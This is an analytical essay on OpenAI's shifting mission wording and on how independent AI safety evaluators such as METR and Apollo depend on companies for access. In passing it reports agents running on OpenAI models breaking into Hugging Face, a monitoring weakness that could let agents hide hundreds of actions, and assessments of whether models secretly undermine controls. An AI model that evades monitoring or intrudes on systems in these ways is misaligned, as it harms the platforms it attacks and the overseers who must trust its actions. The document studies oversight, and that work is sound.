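In its tax filings for the first two years, OpenAI wrote that it was building AI "as part of a larger community" and wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities". The entire mission statement in OpenAI's 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence means AI that can do most of the work people do.

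Press reports have described this history inaccurately. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that "safely" had appeared in every earlier filing, but it had appeared in only two. There were also six versions of the statement, so it changed five times, not six. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the texts line by line and correctly reported that "safely" was added in the 2022 form. The word OpenAI removed in 2024 was therefore not in its original statement. However, all eight earlier forms had mentioned safe AI in some way, and the new statement does not.

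The 2021 change attracted less attention, although it may reveal more about the business. OpenAI's stated purpose went from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying the technology itself. TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI's growth raises questions about charitable compliance* reported that in its 2016 application for tax exemption, OpenAI wrote that it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment". By 2020, a year before the mission statement changed, it was letting selected developers build applications on its GPT-3 model.

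### Money and structure beside the wording

The tax years in the table can mislead, because OpenAI usually signed each form more than ten months after the year ended. An officer signed the 2018 form, which drops OpenAI's promise of openness, in November 2019, eight months after OpenAI announced the company. Judging by the tax year alone, OpenAI would seem to have dropped the promise before it created the company. The next table therefore uses signing dates or, for 2022, the deadline.

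| Money or structure | Next form | Change in the mission statement |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019: OpenAI announces a company with capped profits. Microsoft invests $1 billion that year | Signed 15 November 2019 | Drops openness and community |
| 2022 and 2023: ChatGPT appears, and Microsoft's investment grows toward $13 billion | Due by 15 November 2023 | Adds "safely" |
| October 2024: investors provide $6.6 billion, which will become debt unless OpenAI converts to a more conventional company | Signed 13 November 2024 | None |
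| October 2025: OpenAI converts, and the nonprofit holds about a quarter of the shares | Signed 17 November 2025 | Drops safety and the phrase about financial return |

Both times OpenAI removed a promise, it had just changed its structure to attract investors. This fits the explanation that dependence on funders shapes the stated purpose. But OpenAI strengthened the safety wording while Microsoft was investing far more than before, which does not fit a steady drift toward investors' interests.

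In its November 2024 form, OpenAI repeated that it was unconstrained by a need to generate financial return, about six weeks after accepting money on terms that pushed it to let investors earn unlimited profits. Keeping the phrase was probably more misleading than removing it a year later. A researcher who relied on the mission statement alone would date the change to 2025, although the investors' terms were in place in 2024.

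### What the 2024 sentence means

Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, drew attention to the missing words (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). He thinks the changes signal that OpenAI now puts its profits ahead of the safety of its products. The timing supports this, and so does the choice of words to remove, since promises about safety and financial return are the ones most likely to cost an investor money. Ebrahim also cites a report that OpenAI had disbanded its "mission alignment" team.

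The best reason to doubt this reading is that the sentence closely matches the mission in the Charter, a statement of principles that OpenAI published in 2018. OpenAI therefore had two official versions of its mission for about seven years, and the 2025 wording was a large change from the earlier tax forms but not from the Charter.

The tax forms had used a similar short version before. In the section on the year's achievements, OpenAI's filings for 2020 and 2021 give the mission as "the development of Artificial General Intelligence that benefits humanity", without the word "safe". The 2024 form does the reverse. Its mission statement omits safety, but its achievements section refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity" and describes a new committee on safety and security.

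There are also signs that nobody read the 2024 form very closely. The nonprofit had changed its name from OpenAI Inc to the OpenAI Foundation, and someone seems to have replaced the old name with the new one throughout. A training programme called OpenAI Scholars became "OpenAI Foundation Scholars", and the form describes the nonprofit as the governing body "for all of OpenAI Foundation", which would mean that it governs itself.

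This doesn't prove that the mission statement was careless too. A search-and-replace cannot turn three clauses into one sentence, so somebody chose the shorter version. OpenAI also stated in its 2022 filing that the board reviewed and approved the entire tax form. Most likely, OpenAI wanted the form to match the mission that the nonprofit and the company had just agreed to share. If so, the form only recorded the choice of that sentence for the restructuring, and that choice is the one to examine.

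Even on this explanation, the tax form repeats the Charter's mission sentence without the safety commitments that surrounded it. When OpenAI announced the company in 2019, it cited one of those commitments, a willingness to merge with another organisation to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise. OpenAI still says on its website that the mission requires advances in safety as well as capability, but it can change that text at any time.

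### What the attorneys general secured

The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in the states where OpenAI has its headquarters and its legal home. They could have opposed the restructuring, and OpenAI negotiated with them for nearly a year. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, they obtained 20 concessions. Ebrahim describes three arrangements that bear on safety:

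- A safety and security committee of the foundation's board can require measures that may include halting the release of a product.
- The company's directors must consider only the mission, and not finances, when they decide matters of safety and security.
- The foundation appoints all of the company's directors.

These arrangements are stronger than anything in the tax forms. The forms' promise to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" covered everything OpenAI did but set out no procedure. The second arrangement keeps part of that promise for safety decisions and gives the attorneys general something to enforce. Not For Private Gain calls it the most important concession.

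It also makes the wording of the mission matter more. Suppose the safety team wants three more months to test a model that could help doctors diagnose cancer. A director who may not mention revenue can still argue that delay would deprive humanity of the benefits. Under a mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", the safety team could respond by pointing to the word "safely". Under the new sentence, it has to argue that an unsafe model would not benefit all of humanity, which is reasonable but easier to dispute. Ebrahim similarly argues that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it.

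Ebrahim is less convincing in arguing that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control by keeping only 26 per cent of the shares. Control can differ from ownership. UL Standards & Engagement, for example, holds most of the votes in its testing company through special shares. OpenAI's foundation appoints every director, which gives it a great deal of control, at least on paper. Microsoft owned slightly more of the company, 27 per cent, but did not have that power.

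The people who hold the power are a more serious problem. When Ebrahim wrote, all but one of the directors served on both boards, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The foundation also has a financial reason to be lenient, because its charitable work depends on the share price of the company it oversees. That is a conflict of interest even if nobody on the board is greedy. The foundation's shares and rights to buy more were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* presents the ordinary shares as a way of "aligning long-term incentives around impact and growth". But if the foundation's safety committee blocked a major release and OpenAI's value fell by 10 per cent, the foundation would lose nearly $17 billion that it could have spent on medical research.

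The foundation has begun to spend more since the restructuring. In March 2026 it promised $1 billion in grants over the next year for causes including health research and dealing with AI's effects on jobs and mental health (WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026)). The foundation's chair, Bret Taylor (2026), stated its mission in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* in the same words as the 2024 form. In December 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), based on the tax filing for 2025, that the foundation was now the largest American charity by assets. It had given about $41 million in 2025, roughly one dollar for every $4,000 it held. That comparison is a little unfair, since the restructuring came only in October of that year and the foundation had approved $1 billion in the eight months before the report.

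### Whether investors caused the changes

The evidence that investors changed OpenAI's structure is unusually good. Those who put in $6.6 billion in 2024 made their investment conditional on a change in structure, which OpenAI completed a year later. There is no comparable evidence that investors influenced the wording of its statement of purpose. No public record shows an investor asking OpenAI to remove "safely", and most investors probably never read the tax filing.

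OpenAI's managers also wanted far more money before Microsoft became a sponsor. According to OpenAI's timeline of its early disputes, co-founder Elon Musk demanded control of a for-profit version in 2017 and told the others in December 2018 to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI published the timeline while Musk was suing it, and chose quotations that suited its case. Still, the timeline suggests that the cost of building AI drove the search for investors, whose terms then shaped what OpenAI did next. An organisation can drift toward sponsors because it needs them, even before any particular sponsor has asked for anything.

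### From the texts to the conduct

The forms are good evidence of when OpenAI's public promises changed. They show that it dropped openness first, kept its statement about financial return for six more years, and strengthened its safety wording before removing it. Dropping openness and removing the safety wording moved the stated purpose toward investors' interests. The mission statements provide almost no evidence about whether OpenAI became less careful about safety.

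OpenAI's mission statements for 2022 and 2023 are identical, although November 2023 brought a major test of the nonprofit's power over the company. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days, and three of the four directors behind the dismissal left the board. Other parts of the forms do show some of the upheaval. The number of voting directors fell from nine to three, and the 2023 form lists a second chief executive, Emmett Shear.

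OpenAI's descriptions of its activities are also more informative than its mission statements. In its 2022 filing, OpenAI wrote that its companies followed "uncompromised principles of safety" and were "unencumbered by profit incentives". The 2023 filing repeats the sentence about the companies' legal duty but omits both phrases, a year before the mission statement changed. In 2020 OpenAI reported that it reviewed every application built on its technology before it went live. In 2021 it wrote only that its system allowed such reviews, and that better safeguards had let it remove the waiting list. This change could mean weaker checks or better automatic ones, and records of misuse would show which.

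Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor whom WTOP News quotes, thinks tax forms are poorly suited to showing how far OpenAI pursues its charitable mission. In Mittendorf's view, whether its products serve humanity matters as much as whether the wealth it creates goes to charitable ends. To find out whether OpenAI's conduct drifted, a researcher would need at least the following, for several years on either side of 2019 and October 2025:

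- how many releases the board or its safety committee examined, and how many it delayed or stopped;
- how long OpenAI tested each major model before release, and what share of its staff and computing power it gave to safety research;
- how much it published about its models' design and training, which would test the lost promise of openness;
- the same figures for a rival that kept its structure, since competition may have hurried every AI company.

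The committee's refusals would be the most informative evidence. If it delayed a profitable model against the company's wishes, that would count heavily against drift, whatever the mission statement omitted. If it never delayed anything, the company might have been careful enough to need no correction, or the committee might have been unwilling to correct it. Telling which would require the committee's minutes or findings from outside evaluators with access to the models.

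## AI safety bodies that depend on AI companies

OpenAI's safety committee is part of the organisation it is supposed to check. Private bodies that study AI companies' safety practices from outside also depend on those companies. Some take their money, while others refuse it but still need access to unreleased models, internal records and staff, any of which a company can withhold.

| Body | Money from AI companies | What else it needs from them |
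|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Yes, along with foundation grants | Their participation |
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes, as its main support | Board members and safety information |
| Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture | Yes, from Anthropic | Access, and Accenture's other business with Anthropic |
| METR, a nonprofit evaluator | No | Access and free use of models |
| AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing | No | Access and free use of models |

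### The membership bodies

Amazon, Facebook, Google, its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016. Its stated purposes were to develop best practices, improve public understanding of AI and provide an open platform for discussing AI's effects. The companies said they did not intend it to lobby governments and promised equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate directors. One of the first non-corporate directors was Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI when it was still purely a nonprofit. He later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Such career moves can make a board less balanced even if its rules stay the same.

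The Partnership on AI's stated mission has changed little. By the early 2020s it was to bring diverse voices together so that AI would benefit people and society. Neither the original mission nor this one included inspecting member companies or reporting which of them ignored its advice, so a body like this can be ineffective without drifting from its stated purpose.

Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2020 for roughly that reason. It said civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking, and that it had not seen the Partnership change the companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society groups systematically. The shrinking role would be a sign of drift if the Partnership's records confirmed it. The second complaint is about results, and companies can ignore a forum without having captured it. A better test would be to compare how often members and similar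 non-members followed the Partnership's recommendations.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It aimed to advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with governments and others, and support the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. By 2025 it listed only the first three as its core objectives. This change moved its wording away from promoting its members' products, though people from those companies govern it.

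The Forum is openly an industry body, so it had little independence to lose. Its members might still want it to be strict, for the same reason that nuclear plant owners wanted strict inspectors. But the Forum has not announced any power to grade its members or shame the worst of them.

The two bodies' income is hard to compare because American nonprofits publish their total income in tax filings but can usually leave out donors' names. The filings alone therefore can't show whether either body has come to rely on fewer companies.

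### An evaluator that refuses company money

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. METR says its mission is to discover and publish evidence about what advanced AI systems can do, the risks they pose and how well safeguards work, "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". It used to focus on measuring what AI agents could do, but now also studies whether they might act against human intentions and whether anyone would notice. This newer work requires much more information from inside AI companies.

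METR gets its funding from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and, according to its *Why donate?*, also refuses donations made by their employees or at their direction. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute.

METR has grown despite these rules. CNBC (2026) reported that it received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and raised around $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. The figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. If they spread the $71 million over three years, METR would receive about $24 million a year, less than twice its 2024 contributions. In either case, no AI company could bankrupt METR by withdrawing a fee.

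A company could make much of METR's work impossible by refusing access. METR also uses large amounts of AI for its research without paying the usual price. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes METR's admission that receiving these benefits "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI also accepts credits for using leading AI companies' models, though it refuses cash from those companies and their executives.

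*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who controls the resources an evaluation needs and whether the provider can take them away. Under its scheme, an evaluator controls a philanthropic grant for as long as it lasts, but only partly controls credits from a company. In the paper's study of twelve African projects, evaluators who designed a test but did not control these resources never had more than partial independence. The sample is small and the setting is different, but METR is in a similar position because it chooses its own methods while the companies decide whether it can apply them to their secret models.

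### Personal and donor ties

METR's critics are more concerned about personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with AI company staff, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the disclosure understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw, and Gyges thinks that under this standard METR could not check Anthropic at all. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a partisan opinion piece, adds that Paul Christiano, who led METR's parent organisation, was once Amodei's housemate. It also points to METR's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has supporters at Anthropic.

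Gyges's comparison is the stronger argument because it applies a standard that another profession already uses. The housemate story concerns the former head of an organization that METR left in 2023. Effective altruists also disagree about Anthropic, and many of them fear AI more than its developers do, so belonging to the same movement could make a reviewer harsher on the company.

Donor ties have received less attention. The rule on METR's donation page covers company employees and does not mention investors. METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences among its supporters. Jaan Tallinn, the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, took part in it. Either man gains when Anthropic does well if he still holds shares, but Tallinn also signed the 2023 open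 letter calling for a pause in training more powerful models. It is hard to guess which way these ties would influence METR.

METR replies that it controls its research methods, discloses conflicts it can't remove and now has a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the skills a project needs against possible bias. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who previously worked on nuclear power, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths. That would justify hiring people with ties to AI companies, but not assigning them to review their friends' work.

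### From a pledge to a contract

In the summer of 2026, agents powered by OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software, and the arguments about access became urgent. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigate. Reuters reported that the investigation was planned as a two-day visit but took six days over three visits. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

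METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also said they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, and that their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction were influenced by the risk of deterring other developers from inviting outsiders after an accident. METR took no payment for the work. Because the account of these influences comes from the evaluators themselves, it is unusually direct evidence that the need for access can affect what an evaluator writes.

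On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down and promised "employee-like access" for outside evaluators working inside Anthropic. They would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence".

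Anthropic then chose Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator and agreed to pay for the work directly. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each committed at least $1 billion to developing safeguards. Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's products to businesses, so a harsh report could cost Accenture more than an evaluation fee. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better in the long term.

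At the end of September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which endorsed independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work. Trump called it "morally binding". More than 200 researchers signed a letter demanding broad access, control over findings and protection from retaliation.

In mid-October, Reuters reported that the companies had sought much more control than their public statements suggested. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' publications because they feared losing trade secrets. Ideas under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at a rival at the same time.

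Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve full reports and redacted only confidential information. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. The sources were anonymous, but Reuters had also seen a contract that let a company block the publication of confidential information.

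Around the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. A spokesperson said they had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors.

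Neither side has published enough to establish the reason for the dismissals. The dismissals could discourage employees from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI was right about the policy violations. An employee who doesn't know which conversations are allowed has a good reason to avoid all of them, and evaluators then lose contact with the people most likely to tell them what to look for.

### Anthropic's terms in October

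Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. The highest tier adds employee-like access, and METR was the only evaluator in it.

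Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and about the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that even METR colleagues working with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This reduces the risk of leaks, but fewer people can catch the team's mistakes.

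Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors station examiners inside the largest banks, but acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR. Gyges's most serious objection is that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their terms, and the table summarises the first assessments.

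| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with a set list of claims to test |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
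| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers |

The four assessments cover serious subjects. Apollo, for example, is to examine whether training rewarded models for undermining controls, whether hard tests provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened inside OpenAI and whether it would be visible in the models' reasoning. But none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list.

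Critics thought the terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for such work, that assessors could ask to meet more employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships. A short pilot is a reasonable way to begin, but Altman had promised continuing, employee-like access.

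Goodfire is the hardest of the four to classify. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company that mainly helps OpenAI's researchers improve their models is closer to a contractor than an inspector.

### Who can redact, delay or veto

The terms vary even for the same evaluator. The table below also draws on notes METR attached to its reports, including METR (2026), which summarizes its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model.

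| Arrangement | Can the company block publication? | What can it remove? | What can the evaluator say about removals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Yes, its communications and legal staff had to approve the post | Anything, by refusing approval | METR disclosed the need for approval |
| METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary | Sensitive information | Nothing |
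| METR's misalignment review for Anthropic, 20 October | Yes | Any part | METR stated that there were none |
| Anthropic's lowest tier | Yes | Anything, by refusing approval | Depends on approval |
| Anthropic's upper two tiers | No | Information in narrow categories | They can dispute removals without revealing the content |
| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI | No general veto announced, but OpenAI can ask for delays | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions |

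CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a July and August pilot that produced a 61-page report for OpenAI. The report covered several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The public got a summary and could not tell whether OpenAI had removed anything from it. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

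Apollo's contract also restricts what it can publish from conversations. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps gossip out of a technical report, but it gives OpenAI considerable control over what Apollo can report about events that left no written record.

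OpenAI can also withhold information before Apollo sees it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can cite security, intellectual property or technical difficulty as reasons, though it promised not to hide data merely because they were unfavourable. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily check whether it keeps that promise, and disclosing redactions doesn't cover evidence that Apollo never received.

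Short testing periods can also keep problems out of an evaluator's report, even if the company censors nothing. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days, got four, and reduced the scope of its work. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

### What METR's reviews reveal about its independence

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its own models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) noted that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against human intentions) from very low in February to low. Anthropic also gave METR a longer internal version of the report to review.

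Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' still limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

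Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. METR said it had changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check. So METR was willing to criticise a company it depended on for access, and Anthropic let the criticism appear. This counts against the simplest version of capture, in which the evaluator says whatever the company wants.

METR's criticism of Anthropic's reasoning is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because METR agreed with Anthropic's rating. An evaluator anxious to keep its access might criticise the reasoning and accept the conclusion, but so would an honest evaluator that found the conclusion correct but poorly argued. Readers also see only the reviews that companies allow, and might not know if Anthropic had vetoed another one.

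METR also said that examples in the internal report, which Anthropic left out of the public version, made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic did not alter METR's review, but without the examples, readers could not judge how much weaker the monitoring was or whether METR had interpreted them correctly.

A second review on 5 November was more awkward for Anthropic. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, although Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. METR also found that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time.

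In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but this time it thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. That is closer to disagreeing with a sponsor on a question the sponsor cares about.

Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions. Zvi complained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material included an analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the second is a safety argument, but an outsider would need the redacted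 information to decide whether METR was right.

So far, METR does not seem to have lost access because of its criticism. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and a March 2026 exercise that found several weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards. This fits the idea that a sponsor sometimes needs a credible critic, especially when politicians, investors and its own staff are all worried about safety.

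### Changing who pays

Most proposals try to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. The simplest is a central fund that companies would pay into, perhaps through a compulsory levy. Someone else would assign the auditors, so a company that disliked a report could not give the next contract to a more lenient firm.

The Gujarat experiment suggests that such a fund could help if it came with random assignment and repeat checks. It would also need managers the companies could not control.

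Insurers, rather than AI companies, could fund AI safety bodies. An insurer that covers an AI developer's accidents wants to know how risky the developer is, much as fire insurers in the 1890s wanted to know about wiring. But an insurer that covers losses up to $1 billion pays the same amount after a $1 billion accident as after a $100 billion one, so it has little reason to fund research on the larger accident. Insurers might also exclude AI accidents from their policies.

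*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms so that companies could not shop for a friendly auditor. A separate nonprofit, similar to the board that supervises the auditors of American public companies, would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The paper's many contributors include people from METR, Apollo and UL Solutions, who know the practical problems but whose employers could gain from a larger market for audits.

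METR's main problem is that it depends on companies for access, which none of these payment schemes would have solved. It takes no company money, yet its need for access affected how it wrote about the Hugging Face break-in. Even an independently funded auditor needs a legal right to see the evidence, because otherwise a company can punish it by denying it access.

### Licensing and the first laws

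A licence could state what evidence an evaluator must receive and what it may publish. American bills usually call licensed evaluators independent verification organisations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how the laws differ.

California's SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, lets evaluators earn a state designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Evaluators that want the designation must obtain it by 2028. It may help buyers and courts recognise a competent evaluator, but the law does not require any AI company to hire a designated evaluator. A companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

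Illinois took the opposite approach and made audits compulsory in SB 315. From 2028, large developers of the most advanced AI must undergo an independent audit every year, and qualified professionals must assess catastrophic risks. But unless the rules also control who selects and pays the auditor, the new audit market could resemble Gujarat's old one, where compulsory audits were often false.

The FRONTIER AI Act, a proposed federal law, would combine the two ideas by requiring assessments every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department. That would be a stronger check than either state law, but it would make the government another sponsor. The department already houses the American AI testing institute, and officials restricted the institute's public assessments in 2026. A president who disliked an evaluator's findings might be able to threaten its licence.

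AI companies have supported some of these measures. CNBC reports that Anthropic backed both California laws in August and OpenAI endorsed them on the day the governor signed them. OpenAI also told one of the FRONTIER bill's sponsors that it supported the provision on verification organisations. Stigler would have expected an industry to welcome rules that its smaller competitors could not afford. But responsible companies might also want their rivals to face the same checks, and we can't tell these motives apart from endorsements alone. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the licensing model, helped to draft the federal bill, and its drafts would be better evidence of what the companies asked for.

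### Why it is too early to see drift

These bodies are too young to show drift over decades. The Partnership on AI is ten years old, the Frontier Model Forum is just over three, and METR has been independent for three years. The embedded assessments have been running for weeks or months.

Early records can show whether a body served its sponsors from the start. That is hard to argue of METR, given its criticisms. Contracts can also show where pressure is likely to come from, and so far the likely source is access more than money. In October 2025, METR judged that Anthropic's redactions to an earlier public report were justified on balance. A year later, it had stronger rights to dispute redactions in public, so over this short period the terms became less favorable to the sponsor.

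That improvement followed a series of alarming accidents, a public pledge and intense press coverage. Bernstein's life cycle begins similarly, and the events of 2026 can't show whether the new rights would survive ten years without such pressure. METR's growth may also make it more cautious, as Michels would have expected.

Evaluators could make it possible to test for drift later by all keeping the same records from now on: how many days of access they requested and received, which subjects a company refused, how much it redacted, and whether it invited them back after a critical report. Evaluators who test only publicly available models could serve as a comparison group, because they don't need a company's permission. If METR's reports became milder over a decade and the comparison group's did not, dependence on access would be a likely explanation, but if both became milder, the reason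 might be that the models had become safer.
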